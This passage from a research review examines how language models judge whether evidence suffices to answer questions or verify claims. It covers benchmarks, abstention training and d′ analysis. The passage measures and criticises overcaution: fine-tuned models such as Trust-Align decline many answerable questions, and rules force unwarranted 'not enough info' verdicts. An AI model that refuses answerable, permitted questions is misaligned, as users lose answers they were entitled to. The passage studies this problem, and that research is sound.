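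To measure this, they gave the model the question once without the first needed paragraph and once without the second, and kept the answer it was more confident in. If that answer was correct, the model hadn't needed to connect the two facts. XLNet, a pretrained language model, scored 71.9 answer F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of that depended on connecting facts. A much simpler network did about as well on that part. The method somewhat underestimates a model that already knows the missing fact and connects it correctly.

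Trivedi and colleagues then used removal to test whether models can judge sufficiency. They made three versions of each question. Two lack one needed paragraph each, and the third, the complete version, lacks only an irrelevant one. All three have nine paragraphs, so a model can't use the paragraph count to tell them apart. A model that judges sufficiency correctly for all three versions receives its answer F1 on the complete version, and otherwise it scores zero on the question. A model that always abstains or always answers therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random passes the sufficiency test for one question in eight.

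This made the dataset harder to solve without connecting facts, but less so than one might expect. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads each paragraph separately and so can't connect them. Its score fell from 67.4 on ordinary HotpotQA to 44.1 on the sufficiency test. It classified the context as sufficient if at least two paragraphs looked relevant, which works because every HotpotQA question needs exactly two. In deployment, the number of paragraphs needed isn't known in advance, and two relevant paragraphs might not connect.

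Removal also creates an insufficient example only if nothing else in the context can replace the missing paragraph. In a check of 115 questions, people found two (1.7%) where a randomly chosen irrelevant paragraph could replace the missing one. Each context contains eight such paragraphs, so if they are independent, about one question in eight has at least one replacement. Trivedi and colleagues estimate that this would lower a person's score by about six points, compared with the drop of about 18 points they measured for models on a stricter exact-match score.

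Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the questions in a later dataset, *MuSiQue*, out of simpler ones, which gave them more control over what to remove. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). To make a question unanswerable, they picked one of its simpler questions at random and made sure that its answer appeared nowhere in the context. If they picked the first one here, they would have to remove every paragraph that mentions Nujoma, probably including the one about his successor. They then filled the context back up to 20 paragraphs with distractors. Compared with deleting only the annotated paragraphs, this method makes it less likely that another paragraph supplies the missing answer, but it can remove the evidence for more than one of the simpler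 questions.

Each question appears in both versions, and a model scores zero on the pair unless it correctly judges whether the evidence is sufficient in each. The table compares answer F1 on the answerable questions alone with answer F1 under this paired rule.

| System | Answerable questions only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything at once | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| Selects paragraphs, then answers | 52.3 | 34.8 |
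| Works step by step, reading everything | 46.4 | 32.2 |
| Works step by step, selecting paragraphs | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| Sees one selected paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Sees the paragraphs without the question | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Sees the question without the paragraphs | 4.6 | 0.0 |

The first four systems lost 14 to 17 points under the paired rule. The best one kept about two thirds of its score. If its success at judging sufficiency was unrelated to its success at finding answers, it judged both versions correctly for about two thirds of the questions, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

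The near-zero scores in the last rows are weaker evidence that the dataset is free of cues. A system given only the question scores zero under any paired rule, even if the wording contains cues. The system given only the paragraphs can't find the answer without a question, so it would score almost zero even if it predicted sufficiency perfectly. Detecting a cue in the paragraphs would require scoring sufficiency separately, as Chen, Hua and Xiao did for HotpotQA.

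The labels also have some noise. When one of the dataset's creators judged 50 examples by hand, 45 of the judgements matched the labels. If one label in ten really is wrong, and the errors are independent, almost a fifth of the pairs contain at least one wrong label.

### The point where a model should start to answer

Two versions of a question show whether a model notices a gap, but not how it behaves as evidence accumulates. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, train a language model on four contexts per question, in a method they call Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training. For the question about Namibia, the contexts might look like this:

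| Context | What it contains | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Unrelated or weakly related text | A paragraph on Namibia's geography | Abstain |
| C1 | Part of what is needed | Nujoma was the first president | Abstain |
| C2 | Just enough | The same, and Pohamba succeeded Nujoma | Answer |
| C3 | Enough, with extra text | The same, with another paragraph on Pohamba | Answer |

They built 2,400 such sets, 800 each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset called 2WikiMultiHopQA, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For each context i, they compute how strongly the model prefers answering to abstaining:

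sᵢ = log p(answer | context i) − log p(abstain | context i)

Here "answer" is the first token or first few tokens of the correct answer, and "abstain" is a special token. A positive score means that the model leans towards answering. In addition to ordinary training on the target outputs, there are four losses, where each m is a margin and δ a tolerance:

- **Before the boundary:** max(0, s₀ + m) + max(0, s₁ + m) penalises any leaning towards an answer when the evidence is insufficient.
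- **At the boundary:** max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂) asks for clear abstention at C1 and a clear answer at C2.
- **After the boundary:** max(0, (s₂ − s₃) − δ) penalises a large drop in the score when the extra text arrives.
- **On ordinary questions:** max(0, m − s) keeps the model from drifting towards abstention on answerable questions.

Suppose the margin is 1, s₁ is −0.4 and s₂ is 0.3. Both scores already have the correct sign, but the boundary loss is still 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and it reaches zero only when s₁ is at most −1 and s₂ is at least 1. This loss is the sum of a penalty on C1, much like the one before the boundary, and a penalty on C2. It is meant to teach the transition from C1 to C2, but it never compares their scores. Only the loss after the boundary compares one context with another.

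The main measure is flip accuracy, the share of questions for which the score first becomes positive at C2. The closest competitor is based on SEAL, which trains a model to produce a rejection token and uses that token's probability during generation. One baseline is modelled on R-Tuning, and another is trained only on sufficient contexts.

| Measure | Boundary training | SEAL-style | R-Tuning-style | Answers only |
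|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains at C0 and C1 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.000 |
| Leans towards answering at C2 | 0.833 | 0.930 | 0.570 | 1.000 |
| Keeps its answer score at C3 | 0.719 | 0.904 | 0.456 | 0.658 |
| Flip accuracy | 0.807 | 0.781 | 0.412 | 0.000 |
| F1 on ordinary questions | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.544 | 0.660 |
| Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.163 | 0.778 |

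Boundary training beats the SEAL-style model by only 2.6 points on flip accuracy and 0.6 points on unsupported answers. If each system were tested on a separate sample, the first difference would reach two standard errors only with about 1,900 questions per system, and the second only with about 20,000. Testing both systems on the same questions can reduce those numbers. But Sato and colleagues trained each system with only one random seed, so a second run might reverse the order. Boundary training also has a lower rate of unsupported answers on HotpotQA (0.056 against 0.083) and MuSiQue (0.042 against 0.052) but a higher rate on 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.180 against 0.167).

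The SEAL-style model's advantages are larger. When the evidence first becomes sufficient, it leans towards abstaining on 7% of the questions, compared with 17% for the boundary-trained model. The extra text at C3 also disturbs the boundary-trained model more often, even though one of that model's losses is meant to prevent this. Both models wrongly abstain on almost a quarter of ordinary answerable questions.

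The largest difference in the table is between the model trained only on sufficient contexts and all the others. Adding insufficient contexts in the SEAL style reduces unsupported answers from 0.778 to 0.101, and the boundary losses are associated with a further reduction of only 0.006. The systems with and without these losses also generate their answers differently, so even that small difference may not come from the losses. The experiment is good evidence for including partly sufficient contexts in training, but it hardly shows that a model needs special losses to learn from them.

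### What a deletion can give away

Deleting evidence keeps the claim or question the same but can still leave cues in the remaining evidence, most obviously its length. MuSiQue's refilled contexts and the nine-paragraph versions of HotpotQA control for the number of paragraphs, but Qiu and colleagues' HoVer test does not. Boundary training also leaves a length cue unless other text replaces the fact missing from C1, because C2 contains at least one more fact than C1.

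The augmentation by Atanasova and colleagues links evidence length to the label. Examples with added text keep their verdict, while examples with deleted text become NEI, and so do distractors on their own. A model could therefore learn that longer evidence is more likely to be sufficient. SufficientFacts provides a partial check for this shortcut, since all its evidence has had text removed and about a quarter of it is still sufficient. The original test sets provide a better check because deletion did not produce their labels.

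The augmentation also accepts a deletion only when two models already classify the remaining evidence as insufficient. This reduces wrong labels but excludes the hardest gaps. For example, the *Unison* album case could not enter the training data as a deletion, because all three models classified its evidence as sufficient. A model can learn to detect gaps that the other two detect, but not gaps that all three miss. This limitation is most serious for missing sentences, where shared mistakes were most common.

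Dropping the filter would bring in wrong labels instead. In SufficientFacts, the evidence was still sufficient after 28% of FEVER's sentence deletions and almost 10% of HoVer's. The rates in an unselected sample could be quite different, because the dataset gives equal weight to the three groups of model predictions. But the HoVer figure gives a rough idea of how many labels might be wrong in a test that removes one HoVer fact and assumes the rest is insufficient.

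Training and test examples often come from the same procedure. The software that made the deletions in SufficientFacts also made the augmented training examples, and Sato and colleagues derived their unanswerable test questions from the same three datasets as their training contexts. A model can improve on such tests by learning what this kind of deletion looks like. After the deletion in the COVID-19 example, the evidence gives an exact number of cases, followed by "people with confirmed infection have died". Few writers would produce that sentence, and a model might learn to detect the odd wording instead of the missing number.

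The filter in boundary training may also remove an important hard case. Sato and colleagues discard a set of contexts if C0 or C1 "leaks the answer". If that means the answer's text appears there, the model never has to abstain when the context contains the correct answer. It could then learn to answer whenever the context contains a plausible candidate. For the question about Namibia, the hard case would be a context that includes the right name, by stating that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, but is still insufficient because it doesn't state that Nujoma was the first president.

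Some evidence lacks a needed fact even though nothing was deleted, such as the VitaminC sentences from before an editor added the fact. Researchers could train a model on artificial deletions and test it on these earlier sentences, choosing longer ones so that length doesn't reveal the label. If the model still recognised that the fact was missing, neither odd wording nor short evidence would explain its success.

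## Prompted language models judging whether evidence is enough

Instead of training a model, researchers now often give a language model a claim, some evidence and instructions for choosing a verdict. Such a model hasn't learned from the dataset's training examples that a two-token marker or the phrase "award winning" goes with NEI. But the dataset may still have been in the model's earlier training data, which few developers publish in full. Prompting also adds new confounds, because the output depends on what the model has memorized, how readily it commits to a verdict and how any surrounding code processes its reply.

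### When the search finds something on the subject

NEI is still easy for prompted models when the evidence is off topic and hard when it is related. Some of the clearest results come from the study in which Pavlíček and colleagues traced the Labor Day error. The open model Qwen 3.5 9B judged 193 claims, 65 of them NEI, from FEVER and its adversarial successor, FEVER 2.0. At first, the search tool covered only a collection of sentences that annotators had marked as evidence for the 193 claims. NEI claims have no such sentences, so the collection contained nothing on the subject of 39 of them. The other 26 were variants of claims that did have evidence, so the collection contained related sentences.

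The system got 38 of the 39 right but only 11 of the 26. Pavlíček and colleagues then replaced the small collection with all of FEVER's Wikipedia, where a search can find something related to almost any claim. Correct answers fell from 49 to 14 on the 65 NEI claims but stayed at 101 on the 128 supported and refuted claims. In a later run on claims the study hadn't used before, the system got 67 of 238 NEI claims right (28%).

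Some of the new verdicts may be justified, because FEVER's annotators sometimes missed evidence. Nobody checked the passages behind these verdicts, but the earlier checks of FEVER's labels found too few errors to account for a fall this large. A model can apparently confuse related evidence with sufficient evidence even without being trained on placeholders or random passages.

### Correct answers from memory

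As in the Shakira example, a prompted model may be able to classify a claim as true or false before it reads any evidence. Question-answering tests usually give credit for answers from memory, because they check answers only against a reference.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models answer correctly without enough evidence. They call a context sufficient if its information yields a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

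Applying this definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a language model can do it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. A cruder method, checking whether the context contained the reference answer, reached 81%, even though the test set was designed to be difficult.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini's judgements to sort questions from FreshQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The leading models of the time gave correct answers to between 35% and 62% of the questions whose context Gemini had rated insufficient. The models probably gave most of these answers from memory, but some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could succeed. In other cases the model had to combine memory with the context. For example, one question was about which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series,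 and the context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles.

Researchers often try to control for memory by dropping questions that a model can answer without any context. But a model might fail a question without the context and still need memory to answer it with the context, and this control would keep that question. Joren and colleagues found that many correct answers with insufficient context remained after they applied this control.

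Some of the contexts that Gemini rated insufficient may have been sufficient. It rated 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, although the questions came from the subset built to be answerable from the supplied paragraphs. Truncation doesn't seem to explain this, since raising the limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference. The 115 cases used to check Gemini came from other datasets, so its accuracy on MuSiQue is unknown. If it often missed connections between paragraphs, some of the answers attributed to memory came from the supplied paragraphs.

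Supplying retrieved passages also made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, though the 100% looks more like a reaction to the missing context than an assessment of whether it could answer. Some decrease is appropriate because the passages often contain the answer. But wrong answers were still common when the context was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text may make models more confident.

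### The same claims with the evidence withheld

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested abstention in fact verification more directly. They took 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with question-and-answer evidence. Of these, 105 were supported, 105 refuted, 45 NEI and 45 "conflicting evidence". Each claim came with several passages, usually eight, that mixed its annotated answers with similar-looking answers written for other claims. They left out unanswered questions so that the phrase "No answer could be found" couldn't reveal the label.

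A second condition replaced the claim's own evidence in the packet with answers written for other claims. The number and format of the passages stayed the same, so neither could reveal the change. The judge's instructions also included "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge." A judge that followed these instructions should have answered NEI almost every time.

Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter version did so on 21. The smaller model's verdicts matched the dataset's label in 27 cases (63%), and the larger model's in 17 (81%). Always answering "supported", or always answering "refuted", would have matched 35% of the full sample. Memory is a plausible explanation, because the claims come from AVeriTeC's training set and date from 2020 or earlier, so the models' developers had years to collect the published fact-checks.

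The substitute passages may also have helped, since they were chosen for their similarity to the claim, but one misled the 9B model. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The passage shared little with it besides the number 365, and identified the source of an unrelated story as "a prank website called React 365". The model judged this case correctly as a single judge, but when it proposed quotations in one role and audited them in another, it accepted the passage as refuting the claim.

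The experiment therefore shows how often models give verdicts without the annotated evidence, but not whether those verdicts came from memory, useful passages or misleading resemblance. Testing the models on claims about events after their training would rule out memory.

### How readily a model gives a verdict

With the evidence in place, the larger judge did worse. The table also includes two models from other developers, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B. The NEI-F1 column is calculated from the counts that Pavlíček and colleagues report.

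| Judge | Correct, of 300 | Answered NEI | Correct on NEI, of 45 | NEI-F1 | Correct on conflicting, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 93 | 33 | 0.48 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 151 | 38 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 139 | 36 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 99 | 218 | 42 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Always answers NEI | 45 | 300 | 45 | 0.26 | 0 |

Nemotron answered NEI for almost three quarters of the sample, so it found the most NEI claims but performed worst overall. When it gave a verdict, the 27B Qwen model was right slightly more often than the 9B one (81% against 75%), but it gave far fewer verdicts.

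Comparing the two conditions shows whether the larger Qwen model was better at detecting missing evidence or just less likely to give any verdict. The odds of a verdict are the number of claims with a verdict divided by the number without one. Withholding the evidence reduced these odds from 203/97 to 43/257 for the 9B judge, a factor of 12.5, and from 146/154 to 21/279 for the 27B judge, a factor of 12.6. The close match is partly luck, because the judges gave so few verdicts without evidence that either factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 20. Still, the larger model seems to have had a higher threshold for giving any verdict, and nothing here suggests that it was more sensitive to the evidence.

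That threshold is partly a convention. One claim names two men and states that they received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence reports the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted it as support, as the annotators had, while the 27B and Gemma judges answered NEI because of the missing names. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger models arguably followed it more closely. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the 9B model, and a different wording might have changed the ranking.

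### Abstentions that the model did not choose

Software around the model can also produce an NEI output, as the Labor Day case showed. In that study, Pavlíček and colleagues passed each verdict through rules that could either leave it unchanged or change it to NEI. These rules produced 18 of the 33 mistaken NEI outputs described earlier.

Eight of the 18 came from a rule meant for claims about what someone said. Words such as "declared" or "states" triggered a second check of the speaker and the statement, so the rule also fired on a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", where "states" is a noun. Across all 293 claims in the study, including NEI claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten changes made a correct verdict wrong, five turned a wrong verdict into a correct NEI answer, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with another.

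Most of the model's own 15 abstentions seem to result from a strict standard of proof. For example, when a passage called a film science fiction, the model abstained instead of labeling the claim that it is a horror film as refuted.

The share of NEI outputs that come from the rules rather than the model varies. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical packets for the same claims, this time without the rule about speakers. The final output was NEI in 476 cases where the correct label was supported or refuted. The models produced 391 of these themselves, and rules imposed the other 85. Qwen 3.5 9B was the only model for which rules imposed more than half. Some packets may have lacked the needed evidence, so some of the 476 may not be misjudgements.

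In the fixed-evidence study, a rule overrode a verdict that models agreed on. The claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave figures of 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. Three single judges answered "refuted". But the multi-role procedure had a rule that any period used in a numerical comparison must appear in the claim. The claim included no period, so all six versions of the procedure abstained.

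Some systems leave the NEI decision entirely to a rule. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a language model splits a scientific claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. A separate entailment model then scores each condition against the evidence. The verdict is "refuted" if the entailment model finds a critical condition contradicted, "supported" if it finds all of them supported, and NEI otherwise. The entailment model's training data includes SNLI, so the system could inherit the artifacts of SNLI's neutral class even though it wasn't trained on a fact-verification dataset.

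A confidence threshold then adds a second form of abstention. For each critical condition i, the system takes the difference between the highest support score and the highest contradiction score, and its confidence is the largest absolute difference:

conf = maxᵢ |supportᵢ − contradictionᵢ|

Suppose the evidence is irrelevant and a claim's only critical condition scores 0.04 for support and 0.03 for contradiction. The rule correctly gives NEI, but its confidence is only 0.01, so almost any threshold withholds the answer. If another claim has one condition with scores of 0.95 and 0.02 and a second with no relevant evidence, the verdict is also NEI, but the confidence is 0.93. Raising the threshold therefore removes the clearest NEI cases first. Anyone counting withheld answers would record these cases as uncertain, even though the evidence was obviously missing.

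### The AVeriTeC shared task

In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) tested seven competing systems on the same 1,000 claims from 2024. They chose recent claims partly to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. The systems had to run open models on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. Only 42 claims (4.2%) had the label "not enough evidence", and 17 (1.7%) had the label "conflicting evidence".

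The score gives credit for a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports:

recall = (facts in the reference evidence that the system's evidence supports) / (all facts in the reference evidence)

A verdict counts only if this recall exceeds 0.5. The winning system, from the team CTU AIC, scored 0.33 overall. It also had the highest score on "not enough evidence", at 0.10, and tied for the highest on "conflicting evidence", at 0.06. Four of the seven systems scored zero on both labels.

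The low scores don't show that models almost never recognised insufficient evidence, because a system that gave the correct verdict on every NEI claim would still score only 0.30 if it passed the evidence test on 30% of them. Teams also had little reason to work on these labels, since a system that never predicted either one would lose at most 5.9 points, and some teams dropped them altogether. One team, EFC, predicted them using only a numerical measure of text similarity, without asking the language model about the evidence, and scored zero on both.

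In a human evaluation, people from the participating teams and two volunteers read samples of the evidence that systems had retrieved and chose a verdict from it. When they chose "not enough evidence", the system had chosen the same label 24% of the time, "refuted" 41%, "supported" 30%, and "conflicting evidence" the rest. These percentages are rough because they come from about 37 cases, but a false-support rate of about 30% is much more informative about how the systems judged sufficiency than a score that also depends on retrieval.

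The 2026 studies suggest that the NEI and conflicting-evidence labels are difficult for different reasons. Given the annotators' evidence, the four judges in the fixed-evidence study recognised 73% to 93% of NEI claims but at most 16% of conflicting ones. Retrieval can't explain the poor results on conflicting claims, because the judges didn't have to find the evidence themselves. In the study that also varied the search, the basic system was right on six of seven NEI claims when it searched the annotators' answers and on one of seven when it searched archived web pages. Seven claims are too few to prove much, but the drop is in the same direction as the much larger one on Wikipedia.

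### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Another language model labeled whether each response was an abstention, and its labels matched human judgments on 88% of a checked sample. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. The tested models seldom abstained when they should have answered.

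Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones, and reasoning training made abstention worse. This training rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out intermediate steps, or has it imitate such steps. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from (DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B). Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where the training had improved accuracy. Letting s1.1 write longer reasoning raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

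The reasoning often included uncertainty that the final answer omitted, and it sometimes contained made-up versions of the missing information. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model. Models therefore differ in whether they detect signs of missing information and in whether they act on them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 fact-checking studies used open models with at most 122 billion parameters, so neither body of work shows how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

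Many of the benchmark's questions can be recognised as unanswerable from their wording, and often this is legitimate. Some rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion or concern something nobody knows, so no evidence would change the correct response. The benchmark also includes SQuAD 2.0, which has the wording cues described earlier. The main results include no question-only baseline to show how much these cues could contribute.

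For three of the mathematics and science datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues made the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question. In an invented example, "Ana picks 12 apples and gives 5 away. How many does she have left?" becomes "How many does she have left?" The final question is worded the same in both versions, but the short length and the pronoun with nothing to refer to reveal the label. The reasoning models became worse at abstaining even on items like these, so they can't have been using these cues very successfully. But a model fine-tuned on such pairs could learn to abstain on short questions.

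## What language models learn when fine-tuned to abstain

Fine-tuning a language model on examples that call for abstention could teach it any of three things. It might learn to abstain whenever it sees a cue, such as an empty evidence field. It might become more likely to abstain on every question. Or it might get better at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence, which is the purpose of the training. Papers usually report how often a model abstains on unanswerable questions, but all three outcomes can raise that rate, so telling them apart requires measuring other changes in the model's behavior.

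| What the model learned | Unanswerable, built like the training examples | Unanswerable, built differently | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue | Abstains more | No reliable change | Abstains no more |
| General readiness | Abstains more | Abstains more | Abstains more |
| Better discrimination | Abstains more | Abstains more | Abstains no more |

### Separating readiness from discrimination

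Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals have a standard measure for separating the last two. Let H be the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and F the share of answerable ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure assumes that the model in effect gives each question a score for how unanswerable it looks, and abstains above some cut-off. If the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions form two normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations.

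Moving the cut-off changes H and F but not d′. A model that abstains on 69% of unanswerable questions (H) and 31% of answerable ones (F) has a d′ of 1, and so does a model that abstains on 84% and 50%. Someone who saw only H would think the second model was better.

If the two curves have different widths, moving the cut-off alone can change d′. A cue also raises d′ on any test that contains it, so distinguishing its effect from real discrimination requires a test without the cue. The d′ values below are calculated from the papers' abstention rates, or from accuracies that imply those rates.

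### Changing only the NEI evidence

The encoders that Qiu and colleagues trained on placeholders learned only a cue, but a language model can do the task before any fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SciFact without training, then fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every training set had the same 343 supported examples, 194 refuted examples and 294 NEI claims, and only the evidence attached to the NEI claims varied.

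In the table, "checked recall" is recall on the 54 hard cases that people verified. "Both right" is the share of the 114 paired claims for which the model judged both passages correctly. The tuned rows show averages over five training runs.

| NEI evidence in training | NEI-F1, placeholder | NEI-F1, hard families | Checked recall | F1 on refuted | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 | 0.535 |
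| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 | 0.126 |
| Two hard families | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 | 0.653 |
| All five families | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 | 0.654 |

Placeholder training took away an ability the model already had. Untuned Qwen recognized 52 of the 54 hard cases, but after training on fewer than 300 examples with an empty or fixed marker, it recognized almost none. Its average NEI-F1 on other easy evidence, namely random and position-biased passages, also fell from 0.84 to about 0.34. This should worry anyone who trains a model to reply "unanswerable" to empty or randomly chosen documents, a method that the survey by Wen and colleagues describes.

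Untuned Qwen's recall of 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because the model answered NEI too often. It chose NEI for 45.3% of the main test examples, though only 34.5% had that label, and "refuted" for 9.3%, though 22.6% were labeled that way. After training on all five families, it chose NEI for 34.3%. Together with the F1 scores, these shares imply that the proportion of claims with a definite verdict that it answered NEI fell from about 19% to about 5%, while its recall on NEI examples fell only from about 95% to 90%.

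The close match between 34.3% and 34.5% proves little by itself, because NEI made up 35.4% of the training examples and a model that had learned only that proportion would have produced a similar match. The paired test is better evidence of discrimination, since a model can't pass it by favoring one label. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 53.5% to 65.4%, or by about 14 claims. The best encoder scored 36.5%.

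Qwen did just as well on the pairs when trained on the two hard families alone. The NEI passages in that training data were long, while the insufficient passages in the pairs are nearly all single sentences, so what Qwen learned carried over from long passages to short ones. However, the claims still came from the same dataset, and Qwen is the only language model in the experiment. Qiu and colleagues had planned to include Llama 3.1 8B but dropped it because its answers depended too much on the order of the labels in the prompt.

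### Questions about things that did not exist yet

A benchmark with answerable and unanswerable questions in a new domain can show whether abstention training transfers. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is one such benchmark, built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. Its search tool covers pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The 300 unanswerable questions are about features the wiki documented after that date, and the 700 answerable ones are about older features. One unanswerable question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The search finds pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

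Thakur and colleagues tried to keep the wording from revealing the answer. The same language model wrote both kinds of question with the same prompts, each time adding a question to a short scenario about older parts of the game. A filter rejected questions that contained a year, the name of a month, or words such as "new" or "recently". In a pilot, listing the forbidden words in the prompt made the two kinds of question easier to tell apart.

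A simple classifier scored 0.57 when given only the phrasing, without words that occur in page titles, and 0.80 when item names were included. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Names are harder to judge as a cue, because an unfamiliar name is also a fair reason to doubt that one knows the answer.

Thakur and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned to abstain. Two were trained with Trust-Align, which teaches a model to prefer answers based on retrieved documents and to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. The third, from *Abstain-R1*, was trained by reinforcement learning without any documents. All three started from versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct. The *Abstain-R1* model needs its own prompt template, so Thakur and colleagues also ran the model it was fine-tuned from with that template.

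| Model | Abstains, unanswerable (%) | Abstains, answerable (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0 | 4.3 | 1.89 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 57.3 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7 | 2.4 | 1.61 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 56.4 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, *Abstain-R1* template | 75.7 | 24.1 | 1.40 |
| *Abstain-R1*, same template | 87.7 | 26.9 | 1.78 |

The paper doesn't list how often the untuned models abstained on answerable questions with the ordinary prompt, but the rate can be calculated from its accuracy figures. Qwen2.5 7B was right on 57.9% of all answerable questions and 60.5% of those it attempted, so it must have attempted about 95.7% and abstained on about 4.3%.

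Trust-Align 7B gained 33 points on unanswerable questions and lost 53 on answerable ones, of which it attempted only 42.7%. This mostly reflects a greater readiness to abstain. The figures show no sign that the model's discrimination improved. Its d′ fell from 1.89 to 1.08, which is much too large a drop to be sampling error, but this doesn't prove that training damaged discrimination. If the scores of unanswerable questions were about 1.75 times as spread out as those of answerable ones, a lower cut-off for abstaining would be enough to take the model from the first row to the second.

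Trust-Align tended to decline harder questions, but it also declined many that its own base model could answer. The untuned 7B base model scored 52.4% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align declined and about 65% on those Trust-Align attempted.

Trust-Align learned to use documents only, while this benchmark also gives credit for answers from memory. A model that kept strictly to its documents should abstain when the search misses the relevant page, even if it could answer from memory. Missed searches can account for only about nine of the 57 points, however, because the search returned the passage behind the question in 91.0% of answerable cases. A strict model might also decline when the passage states a rule and the question asks for its consequence, as in a question about breeding pandas that requires applying a rule about dominant and recessive genes. Such cases seem unlikely to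 account for most of the remaining points.

An instruction can produce a similar shift without training. Thakur and colleagues gave six untuned models a single passage per question and a prompt, taken from another benchmark, that allowed answers only from the passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the ordinary prompt. Many of the extra refusals were justified, since the single passage was the right one only 46% of the time.

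*Abstain-R1* does better on this test. With the template held fixed, its training raised abstention by 12 points on unanswerable questions and by less than three on answerable ones, which a change of cut-off can't easily explain. The rise in d′ from 1.40 to 1.78 is about two and a half standard errors. The template raised abstention much more than the training did, but slightly lowered d′. Anyone who compared *Abstain-R1* with its base model under the ordinary prompt would credit the training with a 52-point gain on unanswerable questions, although 40 of those points came from the template.

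None of the three fine-tuned models performs nearly as well as the best untuned ones. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model, abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, for a d′ of about 2.7. Supplying passages helped more than any of this fine-tuning. Across 27 models, some tested with and without written-out reasoning, passages raised average abstention on unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4% and average attempts on answerable ones from 90.6% to 97.3%.

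These rates depend on what counts as abstaining. For example, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item, so it would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure, because a page missing from an old copy of the wiki doesn't show that the item doesn't exist. With retrieval, counting denials as abstentions would raise the average rate from 56.4% to 70.2%. Some of the gain from fine-tuning could therefore come from models that already declined to answer and only learned to cite a lack of information.

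### What the reward sets

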